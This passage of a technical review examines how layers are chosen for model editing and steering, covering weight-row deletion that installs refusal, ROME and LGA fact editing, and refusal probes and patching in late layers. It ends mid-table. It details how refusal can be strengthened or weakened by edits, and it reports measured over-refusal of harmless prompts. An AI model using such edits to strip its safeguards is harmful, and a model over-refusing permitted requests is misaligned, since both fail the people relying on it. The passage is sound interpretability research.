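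Suppose the unrelated tokens give layer 8 scores between 3 and 5 but never give layer 5 more than 0.3. Layer 5's score of 0.9 is then stronger evidence of involvement in the behaviour than layer 8's score, even though it is less than a quarter as large. Testing many layers also produces false positives. In a model with 32 layers, a 5% threshold would pass 1.6 layers on average even if none were connected to the behaviour. One correction is to divide each score by that layer's typical score for unrelated tokens, then record the largest ratio across layers for each unrelated token. A layer passes if its ratio for the real target exceeds 95% of these maxima.

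### Do high scores mark parts that matter?

To find out whether a score marks a significant contribution, researchers have to change the high-scoring parts and measure the effect. Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness to Refusal*, did this for individual rows of the attention and MLP weight matrices. Each row computes one entry of a matrix's output, so setting the row to zero silences that entry. Their results therefore concern choices among hundreds of thousands of rows, but their controls are also relevant to choosing layers.

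They compared seven ways of ranking rows:

- random order
- the average size of a row's weights
- Wanda, which multiplies the weights by the typical size of their inputs
- the average size of a row's output
- integrated gradients with 16 steps
- layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes credit for an output backwards through the model according to fixed rules
- a consensus that averages the ranks from LRP and integrated gradients

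The first test used ordinary text and five base models: LLaMA-3.2-1B and 3B, LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B. The researchers deleted the lowest-ranked rows and measured perplexity. A good ranking should put rows at the bottom that the model can do without. They also calculated each ranking on 8 text samples and on 128, to see how much it changed. These are the results for LLaMA-3.1-8B, which has a perplexity of 10.6 before any deletions:

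| Ranking | Correlation between 8 and 128 samples | Perplexity after deleting the lowest 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Wanda | 0.9998 | 360,083 |
| Average output | 0.994 | 139,874 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.965 | 98 |
| Consensus | 0.945 | 66 |
| LRP | 0.913 | 830 |

A stable ranking isn't necessarily accurate. Wanda's ranking hardly changed with the number of samples, yet following it destroyed the model. But a more stable method can also be more accurate, as integrated gradients was both more stable than LRP and better at finding dispensable rows.

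The last three rankings did better than the others in all five models. Deleting the lowest-ranked 30% of rows gave perplexities between 66 and 993 with these three rankings, and at least 48,000 with every other ranking. Even a perplexity of 66 means serious damage, so the deleted rows are dispensable only relative to other rows. The reverse test, deleting the highest-ranked rows, is less informative because the model collapses whichever ranking is used. For LLaMA-3.1-8B, perplexity rose to about 930,000 with average output and 8.3 million with LRP, but deleting 30% of rows at random also raised it to about 645,000.

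One control suggests that depth accounts for much of the advantage. It deleted as many rows from each layer as a method had, but chose them at random. With LRP's counts, perplexity was 459, better than the 830 for the rows LRP chose and far better than the 762,286 for rows chosen at random throughout the model. Qwen3-8B showed the same pattern. With the counts from integrated gradients, perplexity in LLaMA-3.1-8B was 1,301, compared with 98 for the rows that method chose, so in that case the choice within layers helped a great deal. The paper also calls each weight matrix a "layer", and each block has seven, so the control may have preserved the split between attention and MLPs as well as the depth.

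### Edits that installed refusal

For the second test, Eswar and colleagues tried to make four chat models (the three LLaMA models and Qwen3-8B) refuse more harmful requests. They used 64 matched pairs of harmful and harmless prompts for each of five categories (hate, crime, adult, medical and legal). The target was the margin between common refusal openings and common compliant openings at the last position of the prompt. They deleted rows that favoured compliance more strongly on harmful prompts than on harmless ones, with a penalty against deleting rows that mattered for ordinary text. They tested LRP, integrated gradients and random deletion on every model, and two other rankings on LLaMA-3.1-8B alone, for a total of 70 edited models.

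Rows counted as significant if their scores fell in a top fraction, usually between 0.5% and 10%. For each edited model, this fraction and the strength of the penalty were chosen by searching for the setting with the most refusals of harmful prompts, while keeping perplexity at or below 100 and refusals of the matched harmless prompts at or below 10%. The 10% limit had to be relaxed once. The reported rates are the best results from these searches, so they probably overstate what a setting chosen in advance would achieve, although neighbouring settings usually came within 10 to 20 percentage points of the best.

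The table gives results for LRP in LLaMA-3.1-8B (32 layers). The control deletes the same number of randomly chosen rows in each layer, and its figures are averages over three draws.

| Category | Rows deleted | Harmful prompts refused | Refused with control | Over-refusal on OR-Bench-Hard | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 2% | 82% | 27% | 78% | 13 |
| Crime | 2% | 91% | 26% | 88% | 13 |
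| Adult | 1% | 49% | 4% | 68% | 13 |
| Medical | 10% | 74% | 0.3% | 62% | 40 |
| Legal | 10% | 48% | 0.5% | 68% | 50 |

Before editing, the model's refusal rate ranged from 2% for harmful legal prompts to 49% for hate prompts. Deleting rows chosen by LRP, integrated gradients or the consensus raised the rate to between 82% and 95% for hate and crime. Random deletion gave a rate of at most 38% in any category, and deleting rows chosen by average output lowered the rate. On SorryBench, a separate set of harmful requests, the edits based on LRP, integrated gradients and the consensus gave refusal rates of 76% to 98% for hate and crime.

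The edits had considerable side effects that barely showed in perplexity or on easy harmless prompts. Perplexity rose by only 2 to 4 points for hate and crime, and the models refused no more than 8% of the matched harmless prompts. But on OR-Bench-Hard, whose 1,000 harmless prompts look harmful, over-refusal rose from about 30% to between 57% and 88% across the edits made with the three attribution rankings. Accuracy on GSM8K, which was 51% before the edits, fell by 22 to 34 points for hate and crime.

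No single fraction of rows worked for all categories. With LRP, hate and crime required deleting 2% of rows, while medical and legal required 10%, which reduced GSM8K accuracy to zero. Eswar and colleagues attribute that collapse to the number of deleted rows, since rows strongly associated with the target were rarer in these two categories. The ranking also mattered. Deleting only 1% of rows, as ranked by integrated gradients, produced 58% refusal on medical prompts with a perplexity of 13, though GSM8K accuracy still fell by 33 points.

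The random controls show that LRP picked out particular rows within its layers. Finding the right layers may therefore not be enough if the edit changes the wrong weights. The experiment doesn't show how much the choice of layers contributed, because the control used the same layers as the real edit. It also covers only one ranking in one model.

Some of the measured success may reflect wording, because the single classifier that judged whether each reply was a refusal is sensitive to the same kinds of opening that were used as the target. The audit didn't include gradient norm, gradient × activation or attribution patching, so its support for gradient-based scores comes mainly from integrated gradients. Neither LRP nor integrated gradients was consistently better at installing refusal. Integrated gradients did better in nine of ten comparisons on the two smaller LLaMA models, but each method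 did better in five on the larger LLaMA and Qwen3-8B.

Both methods worked, although they selected mostly different rows. Their top 1% lists overlapped by 3% to 6%, measured as the number of rows on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Different sets of rows can therefore install refusal, and editing one set successfully doesn't show that the model computes the behaviour there. The methods also favoured different depths. For hate in LLaMA-3.1-8B, 44% of the top rows from LRP were in late layers, while 40% of those from integrated gradients were in early layers.

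## Do layers chosen by gradient give better edits?

The most direct tests come from editing facts, because an edited fact is easy to check. Researchers can edit the same fact at many layers, measure each result, and see whether a score calculated beforehand predicts which layer gives the best edit.

### Where a fact is recalled and where to edit it

For many fact-editing methods, researchers choose the layer with causal tracing, a form of activation patching. They run a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of", then run it again with random noise added to the subject's embeddings. The noise cuts the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. They then copy clean activations back into the noised run, one place at a time, and measure how much of the probability returns. ROME's default layer in GPT-J, layer 6 of 28, comes from averaging such results over many facts.

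Hase, Bansal and colleagues, in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this practice in 2023. They took 652 facts that GPT-J already completed correctly and traced each one, restoring five neighbouring MLPs at a time. They then used ROME to insert a false answer at each of nine layers. For every fact and layer, they compared two numbers:

$$\text{tracing effect} = \frac{p_{\text{restored}} - p_{\text{noised}}}{p_{\text{clean}} - p_{\text{noised}}}, \qquad \text{rewrite score} = \frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}}$$

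The tracing effect uses the probability of the true answer, while the rewrite score uses the probability of the false answer before and after the edit. If restoring a layer brought the probability of "Seattle" back to 0.5, the tracing effect would be 0.54. If an edit raised the probability of a false answer from 0.02 to 0.90, the rewrite score would be about 0.90.

The correlation between the tracing effect and the rewrite score was −0.13 at layer 6 and close to zero at most other layers. It would be positive if editing worked best where a fact is recalled. The layer ROME edited explained 94.7% of the variation in rewrite scores ($R^2 = 0.947$), while the tracing effect explained 1.6%. Together they explained 94.8%.

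Nearly all of the variation behind the 94.7% figure must come from ROME's failure at layer 28, the last layer, because ROME averaged above 96% at every other layer tested. The figure therefore doesn't prove that every change of layer matters. The failure makes sense because ROME writes the new fact at the last token of the subject, and no attention follows layer 28 to carry the change to the position that predicts the answer.

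Little variation remained among the other layers, so tracing had little to predict. But tracing did no better on measures with more room to vary. For prompts that reworded the fact, the choice of layer alone explained 27.9% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 30.3%. The result also held for a second set of facts, for GPT-2 XL (48 layers), and for the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers.

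Hase and colleagues then changed the editing task to bring it closer to causal tracing. They tried erasing a fact, strengthening it, and forcing the model to give the true answer when the subject was noised. Across these variants and four editing methods, tracing explained at most another 3.2% of the variation. The largest gain came from the forcing task, which uses the same noised input as tracing.

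Their explanation is that a model builds up information about a subject over many layers, so an edit outside the layers that normally supply a fact can still override what those layers have stored. In their words, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They did not test this hypothesis, and their experiments cover only short English prompts and models of up to 6 billion parameters.

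The result also limits how much attribution patching can help in choosing a layer to edit. Causal tracing measures the exact effect of restoring an activation, which attribution patching estimates from gradients. If the exact effect doesn't predict where an edit will work, a better estimate of it won't either. A gradient score could still help by measuring something else, such as how the output responds to changes in a layer's weights.

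### From activation gradients to weight gradients

An MLP's final step multiplies its internal activations, $k$, by a weight matrix $W$ and adds the result to the residual stream. ROME edits this matrix. Raising the entry in row $a$ and column $b$ by a small amount $\epsilon$ raises entry $a$ of the output by $\epsilon k_b$. This changes the log-probability by about $\epsilon\, g_a k_b$, where $g$ is the gradient with respect to the residual stream after that layer. Collecting these rates for every entry gives

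$$\nabla_W \log p = g\,k^{\top}$$

For $g = (2, -1)$ and $k = (3, 0, 1)$, the weight gradient is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 6 & 0 & 2 \\ -3 & 0 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The weight gradient's length is $\|g\|\,\|k\| = \sqrt{5}\times\sqrt{10} \approx 7.1$, so a layer needs both a large activation gradient $g$ and strong internal activations $k$ to get a large weight gradient. If $k$ is zero, changing the weights has no effect on this prompt, however large $g$ is.

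The same weights act at every token position, so the full gradient is a sum over positions, $\sum_i g_i k_i^{\top}$. ROME, however, writes its change at the subject. At the final layer, only the last position has a gradient, so the weight gradient can be large even though an edit at the subject there can't affect the answer.

### Layer Gradient Analysis

Datta and colleagues base their method, Layer Gradient Analysis (LGA), on two weight gradients. For each editing question they calculate the gradient of the loss for the model's old answer and the gradient for the new answer. They take the inner product of the two and add up the results over a set of questions $\mathcal{Q}$:

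$$S_L = \sum_{Q \in \mathcal{Q}} \nabla_{W_L}\ell(Q, \text{old}) \cdot \nabla_{W_L}\ell(Q, \text{new})$$

The set is about 10% of the data, roughly 100 questions for ZSRE and 30 for WikiBio, a dataset of biographies. They discard outliers with Tukey's rule, then edit the layer with the highest total and test it on the other 90%.

This assumes that one layer can work for a whole dataset. To check, Datta and colleagues edited every fact at every layer and compared the best fixed layer, which they call a golden layer, with the best layer for each fact. In GPT-2 XL on ZSRE, the fixed layer had a rewrite accuracy of 0.9993, compared with 1.0 when the layer was chosen separately for each fact. The difference was statistically significant in ten of the 15 combinations of model and dataset, but it was usually small. The largest gaps were on WikiBio, including 0.854 against 0.930 in Gemma3-12B. The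 best layer for each fact is also a very demanding standard, because choosing it after seeing the results benefits from luck as well as from real differences between facts.

A layer chosen by trial on one dataset usually worked on the others, with an average loss in rewrite accuracy of 0.018, but some losses were much larger. In Gemma3-12B, the layer that did best on a sample of CounterFact, another set of facts, reached only 0.681 on WikiBio, compared with 0.852 for the layer chosen on WikiBio itself.

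These results agree with those of Hase and colleagues. If editing one layer works for nearly every fact in a model, tracing each fact separately can't improve the edits much.

### What the inner product rewards

The intuition behind LGA is that a good layer should matter for both answers, since an edit has to remove one and install the other. A large inner product requires both gradients to be large. It also requires them to point in similar directions, and it's less obvious why an editor should want that. If a small training step of size $\eta$ lowers the loss for the new answer, it changes the loss for the old answer by

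$$\Delta \ell_{\text{old}} \approx -\eta\,\nabla\ell_{\text{old}}\cdot\nabla\ell_{\text{new}}$$

When the inner product is positive, the step that makes the new answer more likely also makes the old one more likely. For example, if an edit should replace "Paris" with "Rome", a layer that raises the probability of city names in general would get a high score, even if it didn't make "Rome" more likely relative to "Paris". A contrastive target removes this shared influence.

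Datta and colleagues also give a formal justification. Let $g'$ be the layer's weight gradient for the new answer and $g$ the one for the old answer. To lower the new answer's loss by $\delta$, a small weight change $\Delta$ has to satisfy $g'\cdot\Delta = -\delta$. The shortest change that does so points directly against $g'$ and has length

$$\|\Delta\| = \frac{\delta}{\|g'\|}$$

An inner product can't exceed the product of the two lengths, so the layer's score for this question, $\phi = g\cdot g'$, is at most $\|g\|\,\|g'\|$. If $G$ is the largest old-answer gradient norm at any layer, then for a positive score

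$$\|g'\| \ge \frac{\phi}{G} \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad \|\Delta\| \le \frac{\delta\,G}{\phi}$$

A higher score guarantees that a smaller weight change will be enough, which should disturb less of what the model already knows.

The algebra is correct, but it gives an upper limit on a quantity that the first formula already provides exactly. Suppose $G = 2$ and there are two candidate layers:

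| Layer | Old gradient norm | New gradient norm | Cosine of angle | Score | Guaranteed limit | Shortest change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 3 | 0.5 | 3 | 0.67 δ | 0.33 δ |
| B | 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 0.50 δ | 0.50 δ |

LGA picks layer B because its guarantee is better, but layer A needs a smaller update. If the only goal were the smallest update, ranking layers by the norm of the new answer's gradient would be enough, so the argument meant to justify LGA actually supports a simpler rule that ignores the old answer.

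The derivation also relies on a first-order approximation, and fact edits aren't small. Raising an answer's probability from 0.001 to 0.9 lowers its loss by 6.8, and the gradient can change many times along the way. ROME also doesn't make this shortest change. It optimises a new output for the subject, then solves for weights that produce it while changing the outputs for other inputs as little as possible. The case for LGA therefore depends on its results.

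### How well the chosen layers worked

Datta and colleagues tested LGA on GPT-2 XL, LLaMA2-7B (32 layers) and Gemma3-12B (48 layers). They compared it with causal tracing and with SaLEM (Salient Layers Editing Model), an earlier method that chooses a layer using only the new answer's gradient. Their overall score averages several measures, including rewrite accuracy, locality, rephrase accuracy (whether a reworded question also gets the new answer), portability (whether the model can reason from the new fact) and fluency.

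In GPT-2 XL, editing the layers chosen by LGA gave an average overall score 1.94% higher than editing those chosen by causal tracing, and 29.40% higher than editing those chosen by SaLEM. These averages cover four datasets and three editing methods: ROME, its variant R-ROME and the related EMMET. The advantage over causal tracing is small, typically 0.01 or 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The advantage over SaLEM looks impressive, but it mostly reflects how badly SaLEM did in this one model. On WikiBio, Datta and colleagues also tried a version of LGA that used only the norm of the new answer's gradient:

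| Model | Causal tracing | SaLEM | New-answer gradient norm | LGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.717 | 0.494 | 0.494 | 0.733 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 0.796 | 0.782 | 0.817 | 0.817 |
| Gemma3-12B | 0.668 | 0.763 | 0.760 | 0.760 |

Including the old answer made a large difference in GPT-2 XL but none in the other two models, where the simple norm did equally well. In Gemma3-12B, all three gradient rules beat causal tracing by a wide margin, but the inner product gave no further benefit.

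A separate experiment suggests how a gradient rule can go wrong in GPT-2 XL. Chun and Hur, in *Comparative Analysis of Techniques for Locating Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, used integrated gradients to score the neurons inside each MLP. These scores selected layer 1, whereas causal tracing selected layer 17. ROME produced the new answer 65.6% of the time at layer 1 and 99.9% at layer 17, and it disturbed unrelated answers more at layer 1. SaLEM had a similarly low rewrite accuracy of 0.68 with ROME on the same model and dataset, so it may also have chosen a very early layer.

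Chun and Hur conclude that integrated gradients preserves unrelated knowledge better, but this was true only with MEMIT, a method that spreads an edit over several layers. Editing layers 1 to 5 gave a locality of 88.0%, compared with 81.9% for layers 13 to 17, but installed the new answer less often (48.3% compared with 64.4%).

### Random layers and brute force

A selection rule should at least beat picking layers at random. Averaged over the three models, LGA's overall score on ZSRE with R-ROME was 8.69% higher than the mean score for three randomly drawn layers. The table also includes a brute-force search, which edits the 10% sample at every layer and keeps the best one. All the selected layers were then tested on the remaining data.

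| Model | Random layers | Causal tracing | LGA | Brute force on the sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.724 | 0.789 | 0.808 | 0.829 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 0.831 | 0.855 | 0.862 | 0.864 |
| Gemma3-12B | 0.709 | 0.751 | 0.782 | 0.826 |

The first three columns are plain averages of rewrite accuracy, rephrase accuracy, locality and portability. For GPT-2 XL, the paper's overall scores for these three rules are lower than the averages here.

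LGA closed about 80% of the gap between random layers and brute-force search in GPT-2 XL, 95% in LLaMA2-7B and 62% in Gemma3-12B. This is good evidence that the score helps identify where to edit. But three random layers are a rough baseline for a model with 48, and choosing a different three could change these percentages considerably.

Speed is a stronger argument for LGA than edit quality. LGA is faster than brute-force search, while causal tracing sometimes took as long as brute force. LGA is also usually slightly better than causal tracing. Brute-force search still gives better edits than LGA, especially in Gemma3-12B, when there is time to run it.

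The advantage also depends on the task. On WikiRecent, a set of recent facts, the three rules scored within about 0.02 of each other in every model, so the choice hardly mattered. SaLEM did best in GPT-2 XL with all three editing methods (0.707 against LGA's 0.700 with R-ROME), causal tracing narrowly led in LLaMA2-7B, and LGA led in Gemma3-12B.

The differences were larger when the researchers made ten edits in a row. They report average gains for LGA of 7.9% over causal tracing and 511% over SaLEM. Most of the 511% seems to come from one case in GPT-2 XL, where SaLEM scored 0.01 and LGA scored 0.65. In Gemma3-12B on ZSRE, LGA had the lowest rewrite accuracy of the three rules after ten edits, at 0.49 against 0.65 for causal tracing. On long unstructured texts in the same model, SaLEM's layer scored 0.47 and LGA's scored 0.36. LGA's lead is less consistent on repeated edits and long texts,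 which are arguably closer to practical use than single short facts.

### The best layer depends on the goal

On ZSRE in Gemma3-12B, the layer chosen by LGA had a higher average score than the layer chosen by causal tracing, but worse locality. Its rewrite accuracy was 0.95, compared with 0.86 for causal tracing, and its locality was 0.77, compared with 0.94. Someone who mainly cared about leaving other answers unchanged would prefer the layer from causal tracing.

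Datta and colleagues' exhaustive search shows how far apart the best layers for different goals can be. This table gives the range of best layers across datasets, counting from 0:

| Goal | GPT-2 XL (48 layers) | LLaMA2-7B (32 layers) | Gemma3-12B (48 layers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the new answer | 15–19 | 4–19 | 13–35 |
| Give it to reworded questions | 17–18 | 6–15 | 40 |
| Leave other answers alone | 47 | 2–30 | 0–46 |
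| Reason from the new fact | 1–29 | 3–16 | 0–42 |
| Write fluently | 6–46 | 3–6 | 32–35 |

The wide ranges partly reflect near-ties. In LLaMA2-7B on ZSRE, for example, layer 10 had a rewrite accuracy of 0.967 and layer 12 had 0.965. The pattern is clearer in GPT-2 XL. On all five datasets, layers 15 to 19 were best for installing the new answer and layer 47 was best for locality.

Layer 47 is the last layer in GPT-2 XL. As in GPT-J, an edit there has almost no way to carry from the subject to the answer, so it probably leaves other answers alone because it does very little. An edit that changed nothing would score perfectly on locality. In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Park and Jo (2026) left this kind of measure out of their layer selection because the layers that scored best on it tended to under-edit.

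Hase and colleagues found a less trivial conflict when they measured whether changing one property of a subject disturbed the model's general description of it. For instance, an edit to an island's location might make the model stop treating it as an island. Later layers generally did better on this measure, whereas earlier layers were mostly better for installing the new answer. Including this measure in the average moved the best layers towards the middle of GPT-J.

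The gradient of the new answer's log-probability contains no information about these side effects. LGA's minimum-update argument uses the size of the weight change as a substitute, but two changes of equal size can have very different effects on unrelated prompts. An editor who cares about locality could shortlist a few layers using a score that takes little compute, then choose the one with the fewest side effects among those that meet a minimum rewrite accuracy.

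### Comparing gradients, tracing and edits in diffusion models

Park and Jo compared three ways of locating facts with the results of actual edits in two masked diffusion models. Such models start with masked tokens and fill them in over several steps, using the text on both sides. LLaDA-8B was trained as a diffusion model from scratch, while developers converted Dream-7B from the ordinary language model Qwen2.5.

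The three methods were causal tracing, gradient × activation on each MLP's output, and knocking out ten neighbouring MLPs by setting their outputs to zero. All three used the last token of the subject. For the comparison with editing, Park and Jo moved a window of four layers up the stack and measured how often MEMIT installed the new answer at each position. They compared the resulting curves with Spearman's $\rho$, a correlation between rankings:

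| Comparison | LLaDA | Dream |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × activation and causal tracing | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Knockout and causal tracing | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Causal tracing and editing success | 0.98 | 0.33 |

Gradients matched the exact interventions well in both models, which suggests that approximation error wasn't a serious problem here. But localisation predicted the best editing layers only in LLaDA. In Dream, the tracing effect fell after the early and middle layers, while edits still worked over a much wider range. We would expect this if edits can override what other layers have stored.

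The table doesn't report the correlation between gradient × activation and editing success, but the other correlations limit its possible values. If all the rankings had used the same windows, it would be between 0.80 and 0.97 in LLaDA and between 0.14 and 0.51 in Dream. The windows differed, so these ranges are only approximate, but they still make it unlikely that the gradient score would have been a good guide to editing in Dream.

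The correlation of 0.98 in LLaDA doesn't contradict Hase and colleagues, who asked whether tracing a fact predicts where to edit that fact. Park and Jo compared averages over many facts, using different facts for tracing and editing. Both averages could peak in the same layers even if individual facts varied at random around them. Neighbouring windows also share three of their four layers, so the curves are smooth and have fewer independent points than windows. Two smooth curves that both rise early and then decline will have a high rank correlation almost automatically.

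Park and Jo ended up choosing layers by direct testing. The best window was layers 4 to 7 in both diffusion models. In the ordinary models paired with them, it was layers 1 to 4 of LLaMA-3-8B (32 layers) and layers 7 to 10 of Qwen2.5-7B (28 layers). The diffusion model Dream started from Qwen2.5's weights but had a different best window, so even a closely related model may need its own search.

### From facts to behaviours

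The testing method is the most useful part of this work to reuse. A researcher who uses gradients to choose a layer for steering or strengthening refusal can compare that layer with several random layers and with a brute-force search on a small sample. Without those comparisons, a successful edit shows only that the chosen layer works, not that it works better than other layers.

The numbers themselves are less likely to transfer to steering. ROME and MEMIT optimise a new output for whichever layer the editor picks, which helps them succeed almost anywhere below the last few layers. A difference-of-means steering vector is not optimised this way. Billa's vector for Paris worked when applied late in Gemma-2-2B but had no effect when applied halfway through, a much sharper contrast than most in the fact-editing results. Choosing the right layer may therefore matter more for steering than a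 2% gain in fact editing suggests.

It is also easier to keep an edit narrow when editing facts. The new fact is tied to a subject such as the Space Needle, and the edit can respond mainly to prompts that mention it. Refusal has no single subject, so an edit has to affect thousands of differently worded harmful requests while leaving harmless ones alone, some of which use the same words. Golden layers are also less certain for refusal, since Gadgil and colleagues found that the best layer for steering varied considerably from prompt to prompt.

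LGA could in principle be applied to refusal, with a compliant opening such as "Sure" as the old answer and "Sorry" as the new one, but none of these experiments tested this. The inner product would give high scores to layers that make both openings more likely, so the difference between the two gradients would be a better starting point for this question. Whether it would choose better layers is also untested.

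An edit also has to work beyond the first token, and Park and Jo show that a well-chosen layer doesn't guarantee this. In LLaDA, edits succeeded 92% of the time for one-token answers but only 27% for four-token answers. In LLaMA-3-8B, the rate fell only from 98% to 89% on the same facts. LLaDA's rate fell so far because the model fills in a long answer gradually, but the edit had been optimised only for the starting state, with every token of the answer still masked. When Park and Jo included partly filled answers in the optimisation, success on four-token answers rose to 73% with the edit at the same layers.

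## Do late layers score highest for refusal?

Probes, correlations and patches of the whole residual stream nearly all give their highest refusal scores in the last third of the model, but gradient scores are less consistent. In Llama-3.1-8B, gradient methods gave the highest scores to early layers in one case, and to both the early layers and the final layer in another.

### Where refusal can be read

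In *EmoRSS*, Miao, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied over-refusal triggered by emotion. For example, a model may explain how to write a story about deception when the user sounds calm, but refuse the same request when the user mentions feeling distressed. To choose a layer for steering, they trained a probe at each layer to separate refused requests from answered ones, using the activation at the last position of the prompt. The probes worked best at layer 22 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B (AUROC 0.998) and layer 25 of 36 in Qwen3-8B (AUROC 0.990), both just inside the last third.

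With scores this close to 1, the probe may work almost as well at many nearby layers, and a different sample of prompts could move the peak. The probe may also detect harm rather than refusal. Half of the requests were harmful, and in the test set Llama-3.1-8B refused every harmful request and only 17% of the harmless ones. A probe that only recognised harmful requests would therefore still score well.

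Even a perfect probe for the decision wouldn't show which layer made it. The residual stream carries information to later layers, so a decision made at layer 14 can still be readable at layer 22. Miao and colleagues tested the probe's direction by adding it at the chosen layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, refusals of harmless requests rose from 17.2% to 24.0%, while a random direction lowered them slightly. In Qwen3-8B, the probe's direction and a random one both raised refusals from 6.3% to 8.9%.

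For their main method, they replaced this direction with a vector built from sparse autoencoder features, which represents the shift that emotional wording causes. Subtracting it reduced over-refusal, and they compared three layers:

| Refusals of harmless emotional requests | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 21.4% | 22.9% |
| Layer chosen by the probe | 7.3% | 7.3% |
| Adjacent layer | 7.8% | 13.0% |
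| Final layer | 16.2% | 24.5% |

The difference between the chosen and adjacent layers in Llama-3.1-8B is about one request out of 128. The final layer did much worse in both models, so steering at a later layer isn't always better. The comparison leaves out the early layers and the first half of the middle third, so it can't show that layer 22 is better than, say, layer 12.

García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus (2025), in *Refusal Steering*, measured a correlation instead. They studied Qwen3-Next-80B, a mixture-of-experts model with 48 layers, which often responds to politically sensitive questions by deflecting or giving a government-aligned answer without openly refusing. They therefore had an AI judge score several sampled replies to each prompt. At each layer, they computed a refusal vector and projected the activation at the last prompt token onto it. The correlation between this projection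 and the judge's score was highest at layer 42, where it reached 0.835.

Their conclusion that refusal operates mainly in the upper layers is based on a correlation, which shows only that activations there vary with refusal. The subject of the prompt could explain much of that correlation. The data contained 1,497 politically sensitive prompts and 3,712 others, including arithmetic, programming and ordinary conversation. A vector that separated politics from arithmetic would also correlate strongly with refusal, even at a layer that had no influence on the reply.

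### Patching every layer

Nguyen and colleagues measured influence more directly, and they also tested whether the way a model learns to refuse changes the result. They started from base versions of Llama-3.1-8B (32 layers), Gemma-2-9B (42 layers) and Qwen3-8B (36 layers), and trained each in three ways:

- supervised fine-tuning (SFT), where the model imitates example replies
- reasoning SFT, where the examples also explain why a request is safe or harmful
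- odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO), where the model learns to favour one reply over another

The training data was only partly fixed across methods, although the paper describes it as fixed. SFT used 20,000 prompts, while ORPO used a different set of 11,179 because it needs pairs of good and bad replies. Some differences between the resulting models may therefore come from the data.

For each of 256 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts, they ran the harmful prompt and replaced the residual stream at one layer with its value from the harmless prompt. They measured the margin $m$, the logit of the most probable refusal token minus that of the most probable compliance token, and expressed the result as

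$$\Delta_l = \frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{harmful}}}{m_{\text{harmless}} - m_{\text{harmful}}}$$

If the margin is 4 on the harmful prompt and −2 on the harmless one, a patch that lowers the harmful prompt's margin to 1 has an effect of 0.5, because it closes half the gap. The effect is 1 when the patch lowers the margin all the way to −2.

The largest effects were at late layers in all nine combinations of model and training method. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because effects inherently rise towards the output in whole-stream patching. The shape of the curves is more informative. In Llama-3.1-8B with SFT or ORPO, the effect fell to its lowest value at layer 12, then rose gradually, with no jump that would single out one late layer. In Gemma-2-9B with reasoning SFT, the effect levelled off from layer 27, about two thirds of the way up. Most of the information that separates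 the two prompts had evidently reached the patched positions by then, even though the highest-scoring layers include 37, 39 and 40.

The paper doesn't specify which token positions the patches covered, which makes the early part of the curves hard to interpret. Eight of the nine models had a positive effect at the first layer, which Nguyen and colleagues attribute to ideas about harm that the base model had already learned. If they patched only the last position, the effect at the first layer should be small, because only one attention sublayer could have brought in information from the request. A large effect would suggest that the patches also covered the request.

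After reasoning SFT, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B write out their reasoning before they answer. The researchers removed this reasoning before classifying replies as refusals. But if they measured the margin at the end of the prompt, it would reflect how the model starts its reasoning rather than whether it refuses.

### Which parts of the late layers matter

After patching whole layers, Nguyen and colleagues looked for important attention heads and MLPs only in each model's five highest-scoring layers, which is why nearly all the components they found are late. They left out early layers because they thought these would reflect inherited ideas about harm rather than the execution of refusal. But someone editing the model might want to act on those ideas. In the Gemma-2-2b-it experiment described earlier, adding a single harm-related feature at layer 5 of 26 made the model refuse.

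Within the late layers, the most important component depended on the training method. The table shows the component with the largest exact patching effect. The number in brackets is the average rank correlation between the original ranking of components and rankings from resampled prompts, so a value near 1 means the order was stable.

| Model | SFT | Reasoning SFT | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (32 layers) | Head 25 in layer 30 (0.75) | MLP 31 (0.81) | MLP 29 (0.63) |
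| Gemma-2-9B (42 layers) | MLP 40 (0.45) | MLP 39 (0.93) | MLP 38 (0.39) |
| Qwen3-8B (36 layers) | MLP 32 (0.79) | MLP 31 (0.90) | MLP 32 (0.87) |

Some of these components work against refusal. In Llama-3.1-8B with SFT, head 25 had an effect of −0.33, so replacing its output with the value from a harmless prompt made refusal more likely. Its effect was weaker after reasoning SFT (−0.20) and ORPO (−0.15). The MLP in layer 31 had an effect of +0.90 after reasoning SFT, accounting for almost the whole difference between the prompts. In Qwen3-8B, the layer 31 MLP opposed refusal after reasoning SFT (−0.36). A score based on absolute values would not show whether a component supports or opposes refusal.

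In Gemma-2-9B, no component clearly had the largest effect after SFT or ORPO. All the components tested had effects between 0.24 and 0.47, which explains why their order changed so much when the prompts were resampled. The measurements also varied between two runs of the ORPO version with the same settings, and 18 of the 256 harmless prompts changed from refused to answered.

Attribution patching sometimes gave a component the opposite sign from exact patching. Approximation error is a more likely cause than the one Nguyen and colleagues give, which is that attribution patching misses indirect effects. The gradient passes through every later layer, so it includes indirect effects to first order.

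### Steering where the direction is longest

A readability measure can be compared with a causal one in the same models. For the readability measure, Nguyen and colleagues divided the length of the refusal direction at each layer by the average length of the activations there. With SFT and ORPO, this ratio peaked at layers 22 to 27 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B and layers 22 to 30 of 36 in Qwen3-8B, then declined. Nguyen and colleagues call these middle layers, but most of them are in the last third. After reasoning SFT, the ratio rose gradually through both models without a sharp peak.

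They then steered towards refusal at five layers chosen for the length of the direction, and separately at the five layers with the largest patching effects. The table shows the percentage of 250 disguised harmful requests that got a harmful answer, before steering and at the highest strength:

| Model and training | Layers chosen by direction length | Layers chosen by patching effect |
|---|---|---|
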